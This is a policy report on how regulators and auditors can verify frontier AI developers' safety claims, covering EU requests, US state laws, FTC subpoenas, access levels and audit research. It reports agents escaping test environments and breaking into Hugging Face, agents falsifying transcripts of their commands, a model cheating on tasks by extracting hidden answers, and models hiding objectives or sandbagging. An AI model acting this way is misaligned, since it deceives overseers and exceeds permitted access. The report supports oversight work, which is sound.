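All this information still comes from the developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such information, including evaluation results.

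Even a regulator that can verify every score may struggle to interpret the scores. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still choose what counts as safe, which evidence is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these as choices. She proposes a public classification of such decisions, which would make them visible without dictating them. This classification would help with the vague thresholds that Stelling and colleagues found in developers' frameworks. Developers would also find it harder to stop testing at a convenient moment if they had to state their stopping rule beforehand.

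### The first letters from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. A legal summary on Mondaq gives the date as August 29, which can't be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed that the Commission had used its powers "this week". The mistake may come from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the requests on the weekend of August 29, which is quoted in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

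*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Most of the requests concerned copyright. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety: how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with those evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen described these as questions about the developers' practices and didn't mention asking for transcripts or scores.

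Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and a company that ignores the second risks a fine. So developers get some warning, although Article 101 doesn't distinguish between first and second requests.

By early November, the Commission had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the law requires, Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But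 the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report can't produce information the developer doesn't have, which is one reason to want the logs or the model as well.

OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the Commission on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far. No Article 92 evaluation of any model was publicly known by early December 2026, four months after the Commission gained the power to conduct one.

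A case against the two companies would test how far the Act reaches. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so some experts think it doesn't cover incidents during internal tests. But a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to manage risks that arise during development. If the narrow reading prevails, the Commission could demand deep access to a model on sale but might learn little about a stronger one that a developer uses only internally. AISI and CAISI have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which can therefore cover models that the law might not.

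The Commission may have begun with letters partly because it lacks staff. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the evaluation unit. AISI's technical staff is more than twice the size of the AI Office's safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Meanwhile, it can hire experts for individual evaluations.

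Politics may also slow the EU down. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase tension. The US government could also ask a developer to refuse the EU access to a model, as it reportedly did with AISI. A developer that agreed would risk a fine, but it could also stop selling the model in Europe.

### California, New York and an incident that didn't count

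American states have mostly required developers to submit reports. California's SB-53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Besides publishing documents, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. SB-53 gives the office no right to the tests behind the summaries.

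SB-53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents without naming the companies.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. It requires similar documents but allows developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state created a testing body like AISI.

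A shorter deadline doesn't help when an incident falls outside the definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB-53 did not require OpenAI to report it, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out. The law recognises four kinds of critical incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
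- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour

Nobody died or was hurt in the July breach, and it fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The breach comes closest to the fourth kind. But OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking ability at the time, and it could argue that the breach had not clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

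The definition depends on how much damage a model happened to do, presumably because the legislators wanted to spare developers from reporting every odd laboratory result. But a regulator that wants to prevent disasters needs to hear about near misses. The 19 unapproved actions in AISI's July tests did no known harm either, and they were among the most informative findings of the year. A state could instead require a report whenever a model enters an outside computer system without permission, which would have covered the July breach without sending the office too many trivial reports.

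### Records through consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, doesn't need an AI statute to demand records. It can investigate most companies for unfair or deceptive practices and ask a court to enforce its demands. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

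Subpoenas can reach material that no system card or state report contains, such as internal messages about whether to publish a bad score. They suit an investigation into a particular claim. If a developer told customers that its model refuses all requests for help with weapons, but its own transcripts showed the model providing such help, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive.

They are much less useful for tracking what frontier models can do. The FTC has to connect the records with a possible injury to consumers or a misleading claim, so a developer that publishes fewer claims gives it less to investigate, and relying on this route alone would encourage developers to publish less. Each investigation also ends, and the next may cover different questions, so the agency wouldn't build up comparable results from one model to the next. It also has no laboratory for testing models.

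### What developers have proposed to Congress

Congress had not passed a law on access to frontier models by early December 2026. Members of the House have introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June. OpenAI and Anthropic have also made proposals, which differ most on what should happen after a model fails a test.

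OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. The blueprint would require testing by CAISI before a model's release, whereas the White House's executive order that month kept testing voluntary. But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Developers would also have to publish reports on their evaluations and hire an outside auditor every year. The federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

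Under this plan, how well CAISI can test models depends on its budget. If the deadline were 30 days and each thorough evaluation took a team 20 working days, two teams could handle two major releases a month. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic released one model and OpenAI released two. If all three had entered the queue together, one would have gone untested. A developer could also time its release for a busy month in the hope of avoiding a test.

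Khan also notes that the developer would write both its safety framework and the report on each model, and decide what to redact from the report as a trade secret. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework, but would not rule on the redactions. Khan suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator, and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over redactions. This would cost little, and it would separate what the government may see from what the public may see.

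Her main worry is that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests that are supposed to replace them. For example, OpenAI wants to measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, but there is no agreed way to do so. In the meantime, developers might answer to neither the states nor a working federal system. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI's tests are ready.

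| | Who tests | What the government receives | What the public receives | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers and outside evaluators, and the Commission if it chooses | Reports on models and incidents, and more records or access on request | Summaries, where needed to manage risks | Yes |
| California's SB-53 | Developers | Incident reports and risk summaries | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model, with deletions | No |
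| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers, CAISI and a yearly auditor | The results of CAISI's tests | Safety frameworks and reports on models, with deletions | No |

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block a model that fails its tests or reverse a release. Anthropic later circulated a more cautious draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

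The underlying records matter more when CAISI has to persuade a court. A judge would want evidence of what the model had done, and the developer would have most of it. If CAISI had not run its own tests or obtained the transcripts, it might have to rely on a system card to prove an imminent danger.

### Secrets, speech and cost

Developers have good reasons to resist compulsory access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and evaluation records may reveal how the developer built it. Even ordinary API access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to infer a model's properties, extract some of its training data or train a cheaper imitation.

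These dangers justify setting conditions on access more than refusing it. Officials can examine weights on the developer's own computers without a copy leaving the building, and the EU regulation allows this because it covers access to the computers that host the model. The EU's experts must also follow security procedures and keep what they learn confidential. The FDA has held drug companies' raw data and manufacturing secrets on similar terms for decades. But the Commission can switch off logging, and a developer that can't record what testers do may also fail to notice an intruder using a tester's account. An independent log that neither side could alter, and that the developer could open only after a suspected theft, would keep the test questions private while still giving the model some protection.

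Goyal and colleagues suggest that the two sides could also bargain. If a company refuses access to a model's internal workings, an auditor might accept more queries and computing power instead. This works only for some purposes.

The US Constitution limits what a government can make a company say in public. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and other disputed content. A law that forced developers to publish their opinions about how dangerous their models are could be blocked for the same reason. A duty to give existing records to a regulator in confidence is easier to defend, because the company doesn't have to tell the public anything. The company can still ask a court to narrow an unreasonably broad demand.

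Trade secrets are also a form of property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered pesticide safety data that Monsanto had given to the EPA. It held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised by law to keep secret, but not for disclosing data the company had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. So the government would be less likely to owe developers compensation if Congress stated beforehand what a testing body may publish. The precedent may not fit AI exactly, because Monsanto received permission to sell its pesticides in return for the data, and an American AI developer needs no such permission to sell its models.

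European courts give companies only limited protection against self-incrimination. Since 1989, the European Commission has been able to make companies in competition cases hand over documents and facts, but not admit to an infringement. A transcript is a document that already exists, so this rule would seldom allow a company to withhold it.

Cost is a weaker objection for large developers than for small ones. Large developers have already recorded most of the evaluation data. The 400 attempts in the invented example could produce at most a billion tokens, or about 4 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. At a price of, say, $10 per million tokens, running them all again would cost about $10,000. The lawyers and engineers who answer a formal request probably cost far more, and Anthropic said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs.

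A new company could find the same duties much harder to afford. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint a tollbooth for a startup about to reach the frontier, and notes that the blueprint doesn't say who would pay. California's threshold of $500 million in revenue spares small companies the heavier duties. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so it can cover a company with a powerful model and hardly any income. Governments could remove this burden by paying for the tests themselves. Khan thinks that with roughly five frontier developers to cover in the US, a public testing body could also be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

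## How much access does an independent check need?

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own staff have, but few checks need all of it. Checking a published score requires different evidence from investigating whether a model is hiding something.

With the least access, testers send the model questions and read its answers. A developer can also show them the probability the model gives each possible next word before it picks one. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting its reply to a request for a weapon recipe with "Sure". A tester who sees only the replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, but one who sees the probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single attempt.

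Deeper access includes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it works on an answer. Testers can search them for signs of deception, or alter them and see how the answer changes. Some testers are also allowed to retrain the model, which is known as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove almost all of a model's refusals, which shows what it could do for someone who stole it.

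Developers also have training data, code, transcripts of internal tests and the engineers who can explain them. A developer can share every transcript without letting outsiders use the model, or let them use the model without disclosing how it ran its own tests.

### What answers alone can't show

Until 2024, as far as the public knew, outside testers of proprietary models had seen little more than the models' answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little. Nobody can try every possible question, so black-box tests can prove that a failure exists but can't rule failures out. They also can't separate the model from the filters around it. Testers with white-box access can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would push the answer towards a chosen target. They can use these gradients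 to search for a jailbreak methodically instead of guessing.

One of their examples is a model that panders to its users' politics. A tester who sees only the model's answers can collect cases where it seems to pander and cases where it doesn't, but one who sees its activations can check whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. If no detector can find a trace, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's views. Failing to find one is stronger evidence of this than a large number of neutral replies.

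Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a milder position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaving open when auditors need more. With black-box access, auditors can see from a system's answers how it behaves in practice and can use the same methods on any type of model, while the developer reveals less.

Later experiments give some support to both positions. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the game can't show which mattered more.

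Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got a different result when they compared tools on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many document openings, which the target model continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

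White-box tools helped on some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best black-box ones, and a tool meant to steer models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The agent using the tools often ignored useful evidence or failed to distinguish it from noise. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a skilled human team might get more from the same tools. Not every customer can use the best black-box tool, because many commercial products accept only chat messages.

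Even the right to retrain a model may not be enough for a reliable check. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked testers to spot models that another team had trained to hide some of their ability. Retraining helped the testers most, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

### Can more queries replace deeper access?

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for shallow access with more queries or more computing power. In each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied the probe's size, how much of the model it could see and how many queries it received, and ran every combination 64 times.

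The researchers trained 1,650 tiny classifiers, each of which gives a yes or no based on five numbers. The first task was to measure fairness, which meant the probe had to estimate the gap between two groups' shares of yes answers. A gap of 1 would mean that one group always gets a yes and the other never does. Except with the smallest probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Enlarging the probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifiers' internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap depends only on the answers.

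Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In the second task, on another 1,500 classifiers, the probe had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers measured how often the probe rated a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 no matter how many queries it had. The classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Extra queries stopped helping after about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. Faking several layers of activations that fit the query is harder than swapping a yes for a no.

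The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of parameters). Each model was instructed either to be truthful or to deceive, and then judged whether statements were true or false. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to classify the reply as a lie or not.

On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, 3,000 transcripts without any activations gave a score of 0.90. With a single layer of activations, 100 transcripts gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so an auditor could ask for one layer and let the developer keep the others private. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The results varied by model. On Mistral's model, deeper layers kept helping, and extra transcripts could make up for having no activations.

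The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model under pressure changed its normal answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More training transcripts often made the results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned features specific to one kind of lie. An auditor looking for an unknown form of deception would face the same problem, and would also lack the labelled lies the researchers trained on.

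These experiments differ greatly from a frontier evaluation. The classifiers in the first two tasks have fewer than 900 parameters each. "Computing power" meant the size of the probe, whereas evaluators of a frontier model use most of their computing power to run the model itself. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the performance of every combination. None of the tasks measured a dangerous ability, and the researchers did not vary retraining rights or access to records. The results give stronger support for matching access to the question than for any particular rate at which queries can substitute for layers.

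### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues proposed three standard access packages, AL1, AL2 and AL3, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each package includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Answers, raw reasoning, earlier snapshots, versions without safeguards | Probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's own data, the filters' verdicts | Activations, gradients, free choice of how to retrain, full access to the filters |
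| Information about the developer's tests | Short assurances about the results | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| What the evaluator can conclude | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses | More reliably, what the model can do and whether its safeguards survive targeted attacks | Whether the developer's reported results hold up, and whether ability remains hidden |

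They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They also use these levels to interpret the EU's Code of Practice, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it in detail.

When they wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators sometimes got less access than even AL1, as when AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access has since improved in some respects. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Some auditors also now work inside developers.

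Longer tests burden the developer. Its staff have to supervise the evaluators, the release may slip, and the model may change so much in 20 working days that the results apply to an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and having one employee coordinate the work.

The packages also combine things a government might want separately. Only AL3 includes full transcripts, along with activations and gradients, but an official who mainly wants to check a published score needs the transcripts far more than the activations. Charnock and colleagues allow developers to mix levels, so a testing body could ask for AL3 records with AL1 access to the model.

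### Running the test again or reading the records

An official can check a score by repeating the test or by inspecting the developer's record of it. The two methods catch different errors.

| What went wrong | Does repeating the test reveal it? | Do the full records reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published its luckiest run | Usually, with enough runs | Yes, if they include every run |
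| The developer stopped elicitation too early | Yes, if the new tester tries harder | Partly, because early trials show whether scores were still rising |
| The model on sale differs from the one tested | Yes | Only if they identify both versions |
| The test or its marking has a bug | Not if the new tester uses the same code | Yes |
| The model looked up the answers | Not from the score alone | Yes |
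| The developer skipped a danger altogether | Only with a new test | No |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a bug that rerunning the same code would not have revealed. TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, came with a ready-made agent whose instructions included worked examples, and some of those examples were actual questions from the test. The researchers noticed this in the logs only after they had finished their runs.

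Sometimes the score depends mostly on how the tester interprets the transcripts. METR (2026) measured the length of software task, in hours of human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting the detected cheating as failure gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Another laboratory that repeated the test would also have to choose how to count cheating, and a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know that the figure depended on that choice.

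A developer's records can be wrong even if the developer is honest. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. Some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all small. To guard against this, a developer would have to record commands somewhere the model can't reach.

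The researchers' data was also incomplete. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. The second time, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the earlier one, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. There was so much material that AI agents, which the researchers described as often unreliable, had to do most of the reading. This was largely why the researchers used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

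### Checking 100 transcripts out of 400

An independent checker can estimate how often a developer's scoring was wrong by reading a random sample instead of the whole record. METR used a random sample to estimate how much influence a single coordinating agent had over the others. Nine of the 30 runs sampled had received assignments that led back to that agent, or 30%. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

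The invented developer from earlier marked 232 of its 400 hacking attempts as passes and 168 as failures. Suppose officials draw 100 of the transcripts at random and a specialist marks them again without seeing the developer's marks. The specialist disagrees with 13 of them. In three the model looked up the answer, and in ten it refused to continue. The estimated error rate is 13%, and the margin of error is

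1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87 ÷ 100) × √(300 ÷ 399) ≈ 0.057

or about 6 percentage points. The first square root measures how much random samples of 100 vary, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The second square root narrows the margin because the officials have already read a quarter of the record. They can conclude that the developer scored between 7% and 19% of the attempts wrongly, or 29 to 75 of the 400. The true number in this example is 52, made up of 12 looked-up answers and 40 refusals.

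A sample of 30 would have given a margin of 12 points, and a sample of 200 would have given about 3. The size of the full record makes little difference. If the developer had run 100,000 attempts, 100 random transcripts would still have given a margin of less than 7 points, so a small testing body can check a very large evaluation.

Although the error rate is 13%, correcting all 52 errors only moves the score from 58% to 61%, because striking out the looked-up answers lowers it and leaving out the refusals raises it. The officials should therefore report the two kinds of error separately. They would know less about the looked-up answers, since three in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 8%.

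Random samples often miss rare disasters. If the model deleted a database in one of the 400 attempts, a sample of 100 would have a one-in-four chance of including that attempt. For such cases, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search of the logs that misses as little as possible, because people can easily weed out the false alarms afterwards.

The specialist would also need software to review the sample. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* checked its software by rereading some of the logs that the software had flagged. This reveals false alarms but not errors that the software missed, so officials should also read some of the unflagged transcripts. They should draw the sample themselves, from a complete list of runs that the developer can no longer change.

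### Protecting the weights and the questions

Developers risk more when they give evaluators deeper access. Outsiders can use output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and activations and gradients may let them reconstruct some of its parameters. Evaluators who attack the filters end up with a list of working methods that would be valuable to criminals. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry one developer's ideas to another. Versions without safeguards are risky even when nobody steals anything, as the accidents during outside tests in July 2026 showed.

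Casper and colleagues argue that legal safeguards could reduce the risk of a leak by evaluators to about the risk employees already pose. Employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements and work through temporary accounts that log what they do. They can also write their tests on a mock version of the model and submit the code to run on the real one, which keeps the weights on the developer's computers. For the deepest access, they can work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

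Evaluators have to protect their questions as well. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to keep both the questions and the weights secret. The method used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending anything, and the test runs only after both have approved the code.

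Google put the weights of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into the enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, supplied dangerous questions that no model had seen before, from a benchmark called AILuminate. Only AVERI could decrypt the questions and answers, and its staff marked the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

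The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them, and here Google owned the model, provided the cloud and ran the service that verified the fingerprint. AVERI also agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of the model's code, because some of it was proprietary. A government that wanted stronger protection could insist on another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

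Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip, but a frontier model needs many linked machines, and the researchers haven't yet extended the method to such setups. The encryption adds less than 5% computing overhead, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

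## Could private auditors do the job instead?

Private groups are among the outsiders who have seen the most of how AI developers work. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has read the raw reasoning of four companies' internal models and now has staff with desks at Anthropic. If private groups can check developers' claims and publish what they find, governments may not need to hold the evidence themselves.

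Brundage and colleagues made the fullest case for this in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues don't think publishing more would achieve the same, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by reading a company's private accounts and giving investors an opinion on them.

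They distrust self-checking because of its mixed record in other industries. They also have doubts about relying on governments alone, and the small size of CAISI and of the AI Office's safety team lends those doubts some support.

An audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of the model or of users' data, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the company as well as the model, including how the company uses AI internally and how its managers make safety decisions. A model that does well in every test can still cause harm if the developer runs it on the company's network with few controls.

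Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far an outsider can rely on them, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly describe a single system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet deliver AAL-3 or AAL-4.

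An AAL-1 auditor could check the hypothetical developer's 58% figure against its 400 transcripts, but would largely have to take the developer's word that there were no other runs. To rule out hidden runs, the auditor would probably need a reliable record of everything the company's computers had done.

Each audit conclusion would also list the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them no longer held, for example because the developer had changed the model.

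Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess developers and would gain from a larger market for audits. The paper also proposes rules that would restrict auditors, such as disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers.

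### Evaluators with desks at the developer

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let in embedded evaluators, third-party auditors whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company had let outsiders test unfinished models since GPT-4. But outside testers had mostly worked through external interfaces shortly before a release.

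*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on September 21 by the research organisation GovAI, explains why outside testing is too narrow. Much of the risk depends on how developers use and control their models internally, which outside testers can't see. GovAI recommends that evaluators embedded in the company cover at least three areas: how developers monitor their own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models behave as intended. It wants the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

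Anthropic has come closest to giving private auditors this job, through its work with METR. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it is willing to share them when enough is at stake. The six can't discuss what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

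Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. For each company, that averages $200 million a year, or 20 times CAISI's budget. Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better but that neither is available yet.

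By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, Faculty's parent company, is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. But it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI. A damaging report from Faculty could hurt a product Accenture relies on.

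On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to maintain an outside auditor or evaluator, internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had, however, agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

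Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor it liked and sending the report only to its own board.

OpenAI cited the accord when it announced agreements with four assessors on November 16. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of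 OpenAI's researchers.

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, after narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after redactions that may remove supporting evidence |
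| METR at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Its findings, after redactions |
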